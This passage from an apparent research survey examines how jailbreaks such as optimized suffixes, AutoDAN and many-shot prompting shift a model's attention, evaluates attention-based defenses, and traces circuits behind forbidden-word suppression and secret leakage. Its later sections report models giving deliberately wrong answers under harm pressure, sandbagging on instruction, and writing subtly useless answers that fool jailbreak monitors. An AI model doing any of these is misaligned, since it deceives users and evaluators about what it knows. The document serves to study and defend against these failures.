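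The correlation also remained when dominance was measured on a single random instruction. A measurement on one request therefore helps predict whether a suffix will work on hundreds of others about different subjects, which suggests a content-agnostic mechanism. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in rank. Many of the suffixes came from different stages of the same searches, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Even the strongest suffixes failed on at least 40 percent of the instructions, so success also depends on the request.

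### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for the same kind of shift in several types of jailbreak. Instead of dominance, they measured how much attention the harmful request receives when the model chooses its first token:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the attack text}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}.$$

In tests of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on 100 harmful requests, the attention rate fell in all four models as GCG optimized a suffix. In Gemma, the median across heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The starting value roughly shows how much attention the request loses to any added text, and the rest of the drop came from the optimization.

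The researchers also studied AutoDAN, which rewrites the text around a request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which places made-up conversations with a compliant assistant before the request. Because these methods do not provide a clear sequence of prompts from failure to success, the researchers started with finished attacks and replaced between 12.5 and 100 percent of the attack text with the letter "x." The more text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

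The trend is consistent, but the letter "x" is a poor control because meaningful text probably attracts more attention than a row of identical letters, whether or not it is part of an attack. Replacing the attack text with ordinary prose of the same length would have been a better test. Attention also shifts under prompt injection, where a model treats text from a low-authority source as an instruction, so a shift alone is not enough to identify the kind of attack.

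### Defenses that change attention

Both groups used their findings to build defenses that work while the model is running and require no further training. Ben-Tov and colleagues select the 1 percent of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens that have the highest attention weights, and shrink them to a tenth of their size. This does not require knowing which part of the prompt is the attack.

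Hu and colleagues instead sharpen the model's attention by dividing the scores $s_i$ by a temperature $T$ below 1 before computing the weights. They keep the total attention to the prompt the same. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are normally 0.73 and 0.27, but at $T = 0.4$ they are 0.92 and 0.08.

Sharpening favors whichever token already has the higher score, so it could also direct more attention to the attack text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that the attack would still fail because the model would lose track of the harmful request and write something off topic. The defense could therefore work without restoring attention to the request, which makes its success weak evidence that attention slipping causes jailbreaks.

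The table shows how each defense affected attack success and the model's usefulness. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary instructions for which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

| Defense | Model | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the largest contributions | Gemma 2 2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Shrink the largest contributions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
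| Shrink the largest contributions | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% |
| Sharpen attention | Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 28% | 87.1% → 84.4% |
| Sharpen attention | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 47% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
| Sharpen attention | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 53% | 79.1% → 76.0% |
| Sharpen attention | Mistral 7B | 100% → 75% | 79.5% → 78.1% |

The two defenses are hard to compare directly. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested only optimized suffixes and chose a mix of prompts, 60 percent of which had worked, while Hu and colleagues used four types of attack and only prompts that had already succeeded. Even the original win rates for Llama 3.1 8B are far apart, so the numbers can only be meaningfully compared within a row. Both defenses reduced usefulness only slightly, by about three percentage points or less. Shrinking the largest contributions also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by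 at most one point.

Sharpening was not clearly better than existing methods. Token Highlighter, which weakens the tokens that seem most important to a jailbreak, did slightly better on average, with an attack success rate of 48 percent, compared with 51 percent for sharpening, and a win rate of 82.9 percent, compared with 80.7 percent. SmoothLLM, which combines the model's answers to many randomly altered copies of a prompt, reduced attack success to 29 percent, but its win rate was only 66.1 percent. The main advantage of sharpening is that it adds no computing time or memory.

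In a harder test, Hu and colleagues optimized new suffixes against the sharpened models, as an attacker who knew about the defense would. The attacks' average success rate was 42 percent without the defense, 34 percent at $T = 0.4$ and 23 percent at $T = 0.2$, although lower temperatures also make the models less useful. At the lowest temperature, the rate fell from 63 to 11 percent for Qwen, but only from 11 to 9 percent for Llama, which already resisted most of these attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested suffixes written for undefended models, so the larger reductions they found may not hold up as well against new suffixes.

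Later defenses are more selective. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) weakens the activations of the tokens most responsible for a jailbreak and adds classifiers that evaluate the request at each layer. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which attention heads to adjust (20 percent by default) and strengthens or weakens each head's output depending on that head's current query.

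### Is the shift a cause or a by-product?

The knockout experiment shows that suffix attacks depend on the path from suffix to template, but it does not show that they work by taking attention away from the request. Blocking this path removes whatever the suffix writes to the template, but it also redistributes the suffix's share of attention among the remaining tokens, because the weights must still add up to 1. Either effect could restore refusal.

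The defense by Ben-Tov and colleagues separates these effects better. It shrinks the largest contributions after the model has computed the attention weights, so none of the attention the suffix loses goes to the request. Most attacks still failed, which suggests that what the suffix contributes is an important part of the attack. The separation is imperfect because the request makes up a larger share of what is left.

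*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) reports more evidence for this in Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. Yin, Han and Li measured how much each attention head contributes to the refusal direction on harmful requests, with and without a successful jailbreak. Under attack, about 20 heads in each model, mostly in the earliest layers, contributed less, while another 17 to 19, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more.

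Yin and colleagues traced the difference between the two groups of heads to the attack text, which typically lowered the signal by about 1.5 standard deviations in the first group and raised it by about as much in the second. The words of the request had similar effects on both. If an attack only drew attention away from the request, it should have weakened both groups. Opposite results were guaranteed because the researchers sorted the heads by whether their signal fell or rose, but the sorting did not guarantee that the difference would come from the attack text.

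They then reduced the refusal signal in the first group directly, using ordinary harmful requests without a jailbreak. The share of harmful answers rose from about zero to 99.5 percent in Llama-3 and 83.7 percent in Llama-2, and changing eight heads produced most of the effect. Doing the same to random heads raised the share to only 4.0 and 10.2 percent. Losing the signal from a few heads is enough to stop a model from refusing. But the researchers changed the heads' output, not their attention, so the experiment does not show how a real attack causes that loss.

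A suffix may also work by encouraging compliance more than by suppressing refusal. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that optimized suffixes strongly activated the heads that signal agreement without weakening those that signal refusal. This differs from what Arditi and colleagues found with the one suffix they studied. The studies identified the relevant heads in different ways, so both results could be correct.

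*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studies jailbreaks that wrap a request in other text, presents the most direct challenge to the attention account. Harmful wrappers drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. The shift therefore cannot explain why some wrapped requests succeed and others fail, though it could still make all of them more likely to succeed.

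These broad measurements of attention could miss a change in a few important heads. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compared attention maps for harmless and jailbreak prompts in three chat models and found consistent but localized changes.

Gautam and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to a single jailbreak prompt from each of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, probes on the activations could predict whether an answer would comply, and they concluded that a simple shift of attention was not the best explanation. But the prompt was the same every time, so attention at the template tokens was also the same. The experiment can therefore only test differences that arise after the answer begins, and it reveals little about how the model chose its first word.

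Their interventions are more informative. Adjusting the attention of selected heads or scaling their output had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance. Removing the heads reduced compliance much more, from a baseline of 74 percent on new jailbreak prompts, and left behavior on harmless prompts close to normal. These heads clearly contribute to the jailbreak, but removing a head eliminates both what it attends to and what it writes, so this result can't separate the two effects.

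In at least one case, changing attention alone made a jailbreak much less effective. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, studied altered images that make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt reduced the images' success rate from 88 to 26 percent. This is good evidence that attention can be causally important, but the experiment restored attention to the system prompt, not to the request.

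Whether a jailbreak succeeds because the request loses attention probably depends on the type of jailbreak. For optimized suffixes, information flowing from the suffix to the template is a cause of the failure, and the request's loss of attention may be only part of how this happens. For handwritten wrappers, the loss of attention looks more like a by-product of adding text. A direct test would increase attention to the request during a suffix attack while holding the suffix's own contribution fixed. If the model then refused, lost attention would be a cause in its own right.

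In either case, a successful attack can leave signs of harm elsewhere in the model, as Zhao and colleagues also found. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that successful attacks seem to bypass the model's safety mechanisms, which stay active but no longer affect the answer. Yin and colleagues built a detector from signals like these and tested it on ten sets of prompts, half of them harmful. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. On one set of attacks, the detector scored 0.98 by reading Gemma 2B's activations, compared with 0.27 when the model's own refusals were used to detect harm. The advantage was smaller in Llama-2 7B, where the average over all ten sets rose only from 0.66 to 0.75.

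## Withholding a forbidden word or a correct answer

Users can see when a model refuses, but a model can also withhold something silently, by choosing a different word or by giving a wrong answer as if it were right. Researchers have traced in detail how Llama-2 follows a rule against saying a particular word and how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Attention heads produce much of the effect in both cases. In Llama-2, they attend to the forbidden word and lower its score, while in Haiku they fail to attend to the right answer.

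### The forbidden-fact task

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang and colleagues instructed Llama-2 7B Chat to complete a statement truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word. If the statement is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and the forbidden word is "California," the model cannot follow both instructions, and it often gives a wrong answer. In the comparison prompts, the forbidden word was a wrong answer ("Florida") or an irrelevant word ("floor"), so the model could still answer correctly.

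Forbidding the model from giving the right answer cut the odds of that answer more than 1,000-fold on average. A drop of that size would lower a probability from 96 percent to about 2 percent. But the researchers included only facts that the model normally got right and for which the ban cut the odds at least 100-fold, so their results describe how suppression works when it succeeds.

They then split the residual stream at the last token into the 1,057 components that add up to it: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. To measure what component *i* contributes, they took its output $r_i$ from a run with the right answer forbidden and put it into a run with another word forbidden. The effect is the change in the log-odds (LO) of the right answer:

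$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i^{\text{right answer forbidden}} + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j^{\text{other word forbidden}}\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_{j} r_j^{\text{other word forbidden}}\Big).$$

Transplanting the top 35 components (28 attention heads and 7 MLPs) together suppressed the right answer as strongly as a real ban. The 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2 needed 36 and 34, although they have many more components in total. The method counts only what a component writes directly to the output, so the 35 are only the part of the mechanism that acts directly on the output. The method would miss a component that helps these heads find the forbidden word.

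The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6 percent of their attention on average, compared with 0.9 percent for the other heads. To test what a head does with a word it attends to, Wang and colleagues fed each head the embedding of one token at a time and measured how much the head changed that token's score relative to other tokens' scores. This change averaged −1.22 for the top ten heads and +0.12 for the rest, so the top heads tend to lower the score of whatever word they attend to.

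The researchers tested whether the attention depends on the word by taking the strongest head's query from a prompt that forbade the right answer and matching it with keys from a prompt that forbade something else. The prompts with the most attention to the forbidden word before the swap still tended to have the most after it. Randomizing the position information in the keys gave a similar result. The head can evidently find a forbidden word regardless of which word it is or where it appears in the prompt.

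Although the correlation was strong, the leading heads did not attend equally to every forbidden word. They attended most to the word when it was the right answer, less when it was a plausible wrong answer, and least when it was irrelevant. So where they attend depends on both the instruction and what the model is about to output.

The 35 components also vary widely. The strongest head gave the forbidden word 57 percent of its attention, while another gave it 0.04 percent. At least one head outside the group attended to the word more, and suppressed it more, than the second head did. Wang and colleagues could not fully work out the attention mechanism of even one head, and they describe the whole set as closer to messy heuristics than to a simple algorithm.

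The heads lower the forbidden word and its near-synonyms in the model's ranking of candidates, and the next candidate moves up, so the model doesn't need a separate step to choose a false answer. For example, if the top candidates for a fact are normally "Football," "Futbol," "FOOT" and "Tennis," and "Football" is forbidden, the model reliably answers "Tennis."

### Copy suppression

A model that was never told to withhold anything can have an attention head that does something similar. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies one in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that only predicts text. Given "All's fair in love and," earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war." This improves the model's predictions on ordinary text.

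The mechanism works for nearly any word. McDougall and colleagues built an idealized query from each token in the vocabulary, as if the model were about to predict it. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the best-matching key was the one for the same token. In 84.7 percent of cases, the token the head attended to was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except attend to predicted tokens and lower their scores, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

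Llama's heads behave as expected if copy suppression were part of the mechanism. A copy-suppressing head needs a word that is both in the prompt and likely to be the next token. "California" meets both conditions when it is forbidden and correct, "Florida" meets the second only partly, and "floor" hardly meets it at all. Llama's heads attend most to "California", then to "Florida", then to "floor". However, nobody has shown that the heads in the two models are the same kind of component. Models also repeat words from their prompts all the time, so a mention alone can't normally have such a strong effect, and the ban must add something.

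Heads like this also make ablation results harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the components that predict a word, the copy-suppressing heads have nothing left to suppress, so the word's score falls by less than the removed components contributed. In one task, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the model's apparent self-repair to this effect.

### Suppression of the wrong word

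If the heads respond to any word that is in the prompt and expected as the answer, they might suppress a word that nobody has forbidden. Wang and colleagues found a head in Llama-2 that tended to attend to "California" even when another word was forbidden. In their Golden Gate Bridge prompt, with "floor" as the forbidden word, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 percent. When the prompt also mentioned in passing that the assistant was from California, that probability fell to 17.7 percent and the top answer became "San Francisco."

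This is about a 120-fold drop in the odds. It would have passed the researchers' 100-fold threshold for genuine bans, even though the prompt forbade only "floor."

To check that the suppressor components were responsible, they restored the outputs of some of them from the run without the mention.

| Outputs restored | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Top suppressor head | 37.3% |
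| Top three suppressor heads | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four MLPs | 94.3% |

Seven components account for nearly all of the error. They responded to a harmless mention much as they did to a ban, so their activation depends only loosely on the instruction's meaning. A safety rule that relied on such components could likewise suppress a true, permitted answer because of an unrelated detail in the prompt.

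Every version of the prompt forbade some word, so the experiment can't show whether the ban on "floor" was needed to activate the heads. Repeating it with no forbidden word would test this. If "California" still lost most of its probability, the cause would be ordinary copy suppression. If it didn't, the ban must activate the heads without properly specifying their target.

The demonstration also covers only a few handpicked examples. A similar mention worked on the 13B model, changing its top answer from "California" to "Sure thing!" Wang and colleagues found none that worked on the 70B model, but they had not analyzed its heads by hand as they had the 7B model's. The larger model may have cleaner heuristics, or the researchers may not have searched enough.

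### When the word comes out anyway

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied the failures that the forbidden-fact experiment had filtered out. Qwen2.5 7B answered 2,500 questions in one word, with and without an instruction not to use the expected answer. Rana called the probability of that answer without the instruction $P_0$, or semantic pressure, and fitted the chance of a violation as

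$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The model said the forbidden word in 5 percent of samples when the pressure to say it was below 0.2, and in 44 percent when the pressure was 0.8 or higher. The instruction is always the same, but the pressure it has to overcome depends on the particular fact. Individual prompts vary widely around this trend.

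Attention to the forbidden word did not distinguish failures from successes. At high pressure it averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Rana had suspected that a model fails when it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not," but this happened in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes. These figures are based on attention averaged over all the heads in a layer, though, and only a few heads may matter, as in Llama-2.

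The difference appeared in the last six of 28 layers. In the final layer, at high pressure, the MLP raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. The combined gap of about 3 points, most of it from the MLP, would multiply the word's odds more than twentyfold if nothing else changed. Part of the gap follows from the definition of a failure, since the model can't output the word unless its score is high, but without the instruction the two groups were nearly identical.

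The instruction to avoid a forbidden word made the word more likely in 27 percent of the cases where the model failed to avoid it, compared with 13 percent of the cases where it succeeded. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for the attention heads behind this kind of rebound in Llama-3 8B by switching off one head at a time. About 30 percent of heads suppressed the forbidden word and 27 percent made it more likely, but 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17.

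Mann and colleagues measured rebound by comparing the forbidden word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. A word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again even if it isn't forbidden, so some of their amplifying heads may just be copying. A better comparison would use a prompt that mentions the word at the same point without forbidding it.

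### A wrong answer for a user with bad intentions

The second circuit concerns answers that the model withholds without being told to. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They call this effect harm pressure, and ask readers to treat the work as preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

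The explanation builds on *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which had traced how Haiku normally answers such questions a few months earlier. When the model is asked whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, a "correct answer" feature is active on the tokens of 1945 and helps form their key. At the end of the prompt, features that represent the need to give a multiple-choice answer help form a query that matches this key. Certain heads, which Goel and colleagues call answer selection heads, therefore attend to the right option and carry its letter forward.

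A head's queries and keys both consist of features, so its attention score splits into one term for each pair. If features with directions $u_m$ and strengths $a_m$ are active at the query position, and features with directions $v_n$ and strengths $b_n$ at the key position, then

$$s = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, b_n\, \big(u_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n\big),$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The full formula also has terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. A pair with a positive term draws attention to a position, and a pair with a negative term reduces it.

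### Three explanations

Goel and colleagues first considered whether the harmful statement changes what Haiku represents as true, in which case the "correct answer" feature should move to the wrong option. The feature became weaker overall, but it was still stronger on the right option for 93 percent of the questions, so Haiku mostly still identifies the right answer while giving the wrong one. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that suppressed concepts stay readable in a model's activations.

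The answer selection heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the right one, so the error must arise in attention or before it. If a later component, such as the last MLP, were reversing a correct choice, the heads should have attended to the right option as usual.

That left the possibility that something interferes with the heads. The researchers noticed a feature at the query position, which they call "refuse and redirect," that is active in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. To see which keys it affects, they compared its interactions in a typical answer selection head with those of 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with "harm detection" keys was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, so the pair strongly reduces attention, while its interaction with "correct answer" keys was negligible.

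Subtracting the refuse-and-redirect feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent. Subtracting it only from the queries of some heads in the middle layers worked equally well. The second result is better evidence of how the feature works, because removing the feature everywhere could change the answer in many ways, while removing it from the queries can change the answer only by changing where those heads attend.

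### Why the right option loses

Some invented numbers show how this can change an answer. Suppose a head gives the right option a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0. Counting only these two, the softmax gives them 88 and 12 percent of the attention:

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} \approx 0.88.$$

If the harm interaction lowers the right option's score by 3, the scores become −1 and 0, and the attention shares become 27 and 73 percent. The head now attends mostly to the wrong option and carries its letter forward, although the "correct answer" feature has not changed.

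If the interaction lowered both scores by 3, the shares would still be 88 and 12 percent, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The refuse-and-redirect feature can therefore change the answer only where harm detection is stronger on the right option than on the wrong one. Making the wrong option look harmful too might undo the effect. In the example, lowering the wrong option's score by 3 makes the scores −1 and −3, which restores the right option's share to 88 percent.

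Goel and colleagues tried this in Haiku, along with the opposite change.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Subtract "refuse and redirect" | 93% |
| Add "harm detection" to the wrong option | 81% |
| Subtract "harm detection" from the right option | No consistent recovery |

The 81 percent result is the counterpart of the California demonstration. The user has still stated a harmful intent, but the model gives the right answer because the mechanism blocks attention to whatever carries the signal, and the wrong option now carries it too.

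Subtracting the harm feature from the right option does surprisingly little. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so removing one feature leaves most of it in place, while refuse-and-redirect is concentrated enough to disable in a single layer. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option also required intervening in more layers, starting earlier. This fits what Lindsey and colleagues described in the same model, where many detectors feed a few features that act on the output. But part of the key-side signal that interacts with refuse-and-redirect lies outside any feature Goel and colleagues identified, so they may be missing an important component.

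Subtracting refuse-and-redirect shows that the wrong answers depend on it. Adding a strong harm signal gives weaker evidence, because it shows only that such a signal can repel attention, and the model might not normally use one that strong.

### Which parts respond to content

In Haiku, the generic part is a query feature that lowers attention to anything marked as harmful and does not interact with the marker for a correct answer. The model can give a wrong answer because the heads have to attend somewhere and now attend less to the right option. This does not require the model to plan a deception or work out which answer would mislead the user.

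The harm signal could involve judgment. The true answer to a dangerous question is usually the one that would help someone cause harm, so a model that recognized this would mark the right option as more harmful. But the features Goel and colleagues describe are active on harmful phrases, so the right option may be marked as more harmful just because it contains more alarming words. An accuracy of 48.1 percent (62 of 129 questions) does not suggest that the model reliably identifies the useful answer and avoids it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing questions whose wrong option sounds more dangerous than the right one. If Haiku then answered correctly more often, the signal would be responding to vocabulary.

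Other behavior in the same model gives some reason to suspect a shallow signal. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku offered a list when asked to search the code-sharing site GitHub for "delicious fish," but said it could not search for "rotten fish," which is unpleasant but harmless. It made the same distinction between robins singing and robins fighting. This is weak evidence, because the post selected its examples and nobody has traced these responses to the same circuit.

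The base version of Haiku still answered all 129 questions correctly after the harmful statement, so the effect depends on something that later training added. That training more likely taught the model to avoid harmful material when writing ordinary refusals than to give wrong letters to dangerous people. The habit would then have carried over to a format where avoidance produces a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues leave this open, along with whether the base model already had the mechanism but did not use it here.

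There are signs of the same interaction in other cases. When a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, Haiku usually declines and recommends a doctor, and a feature for listed symptoms also interacts negatively with refuse-and-redirect. A similar pattern appeared when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. If steering confirms these leads, the model would be using one operation for several subjects, with the content determining only which words it stops attending to. Ignoring a patient's symptoms is worrying because the model may need them to recognize an emergency.

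In Llama-2, the generic and content-specific parts are harder to separate. The heads can lower the score of almost any word, but what they attend to depends partly on the answer the model predicts. That prediction is content-specific because it draws on knowledge about bridges and states, though it doesn't involve judging whether the word should be withheld.

### Wrong answers that look like ignorance

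On a two-option test, a person who doesn't know the answers will get about half of them right, while someone who knows the answers and avoids them will score far below that. Clinicians use this difference to detect patients who fake memory problems. Haiku's 48.1 percent looks like ignorance, and we can tell that the model knew the answers only because it scored perfectly without the harmful statement. A test of dangerous knowledge that triggered harm pressure could therefore underestimate what a model knows. This is a different problem from a letter-only format suppressing refusals.

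*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the clinical test to three small models by telling them to underperform on questions with ten options. None scored significantly below the 10 percent expected from guessing in any of four subjects. Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3 8B followed it, and its accuracy across the subjects fell from 26–58 percent to 16–42 percent. It did this mainly by choosing E and F, which made up 58 percent of its answers. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

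This way of withholding an answer is even cruder than Haiku's, since it barely depends on the content of the options. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), rotated the contents of the options and found that Llama's distribution of letters stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.9994. Llama scored 72 percent when the right answer was at the letter it chose most often.

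Small models can avoid a right answer when the instruction is more specific. When the models were told to choose the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell as low as 2.4 percent and Phi's as low as 3 percent. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) contrasts vague instructions, which produce the shortcut, with specific ones, which make the model use the content. In Cacioli's data, however, Llama had the strongest shortcut and its accuracy never fell below chance under either instruction, so some of the contrast comes from differences between models.

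More capable models can withhold information in ways that a preference for one answer letter or a diverted attention head would not explain. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some frontier models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless, and that more capable models do this better. Writing a long, convincing wrong answer requires knowledge of the subject, so content must matter much more here than in a choice between two letters. These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor in the study, but linear probes on the models' activations detected them reliably.

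Such answers may protect the public, but they also mislead people whom the model wrongly suspects of intending harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules them out. The document, which is newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It allows Claude to decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, but Claude should make clear that it is not helping. By that standard, Haiku's wrong letters are a failure even when the user intends harm.

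## Traces of a suppressed secret in the text

When Llama-2 obeys a ban on the word "California," the word is still in the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it. Confidential information in a system prompt remains available in the same way. A model might stop processing this information, or it might keep processing it and block only the words that would state it. In the second case, the information could still affect everything else the model writes.

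In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for banned concepts inside Llama 3.1 8B. The title refers to a psychological finding that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of one. The study used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. Its prompts invited a concept without naming it, such as by requesting a description of an arctic environment. Each prompt was tested alone and with each of four additions: an instruction to include the concept, a ban that named it, a ban that only described it, and a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

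Linear probes then scored the activations from 0 to 1 for the presence of the concept. At the tokens associated with the concept, in layer 4, the average score was 0.88 when the prompt banned the concept, 0.87 when it asked for the concept and 0.07 when it did neither. High scores are almost unavoidable here because the ban names the concept and the probe reads those tokens. At the last token, in layer 3, the score was 0.67 with the ban and 0.37 with the request. This gap may reflect the prompts' wording rather than a real white bear effect, because the ban ends with the concept's name and the request ends with other words. In most comparisons, probe scores were higher when the prompt asked for a concept than when it banned it.

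A cleaner test is to read the model's activations while it writes something unrelated. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a word like "aquariums." The models represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it, but most still represented it above the baseline for other words. In recent models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to that baseline by the final layer, so it could hardly affect the next token. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that some models could not fully suppress a concept. However, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, summarize its overall result as a return to the level of an unmentioned concept.

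### Does the model watch the banned concept?

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that, on average, banning a concept drew slightly less attention to it than asking for it to be included, about 1.0 percent compared with 1.2 percent. They had expected a ban to draw attention to the concept. A few heads in the middle layers did give the concept more attention under a ban, and the strongest, in layer 14, gave it 6.8 percentage points more.

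The comparison with an unrelated ban is more informative because it tests whether the model monitors the particular thing it must avoid. If it does, a ban on white bears should draw more attention to white bears than a ban on flowers does. If any ban makes the model cautious in the same way, the two bans should shift attention by about the same amount, and this part of suppression would be content-agnostic. Average attention to the concept was 1.04 percent when the ban named it and 0.95 percent when the ban named something else, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .55).

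This null result fits a generic process, but it rests on only seven pairs of prompts, presumably because few prompts contain the concept's words when the ban names something else. The data are compatible with anything from 17 percent less attention to 38 percent more. The average also covers about 1,000 heads, most of which may have nothing to do with suppression. The layer 14 head gave the concept 5.3 points more attention when the ban named it. With so many heads, a few would show a gap like this by chance. But the same two heads ranked highest in both comparisons, which makes chance less likely, so a few heads probably do track the particular concept.

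### Readable but perhaps unused

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, tests whether it does by erasing the information the probe detects.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the model's features by how much a truth probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 features in common. Removing 16 shared features changed 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random ones. Removing 54 shared features changed 27 percent.

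Nobody has run this test on the banned concepts, and Ramnauth and Scassellati leave open whether those concepts play a causal role. Results from another model suggest caution about assuming they do. In Llama, the last-token probes showed the clearest effect of a ban in the first few layers, but when Rana replaced Qwen2.5 7B's activations with ones from a run without the ban, the forbidden word's probability changed only if the replacement was in the late layers.

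Llama's answers show a slight trace of the banned concept. Their similarity to the concept averaged 0.285 under a ban and 0.273 without one, compared with 0.395 for answers that were supposed to include it. Answers under an unrelated ban averaged 0.297, more than under the real ban, so the real ban may have made the text less similar to the concept. But the researchers excluded answers that broke the ban and kept answers in the other conditions that happened to name the concept, which could explain the difference. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the model writes toward a banned concept or away from it.

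### Stories written around a secret word

Irrelevant words in a prompt can influence a model even when nobody has asked it to keep a secret. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may guess that he drives a school bus. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named this effect semantic leakage. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) found that the effect persists when the prompt attributes the preference to someone else. All nine models tested still leaked, and four leaked more than when the preference belonged to the person being described. This suggests that the model isn't just building a coherent picture of that person, and that a concept's presence in the prompt seems to be enough to cause leakage.

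Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether this also happens to secrets. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin," "patience" or "invoice," told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story on any subject. They then showed the same model two stories written with different secrets and asked which one belonged to a given word. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Some models had a strong tendency to pick whichever story came first, so they showed every pair in both orders.

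None of the stories contained the secret word, but many were about it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a separate test, the reader saw one story and got up to 20 guesses to name the exact word.

| Writer | Right story, told not to reveal | Right story, told to actively hide | Exact word guessed, told not to reveal |
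|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

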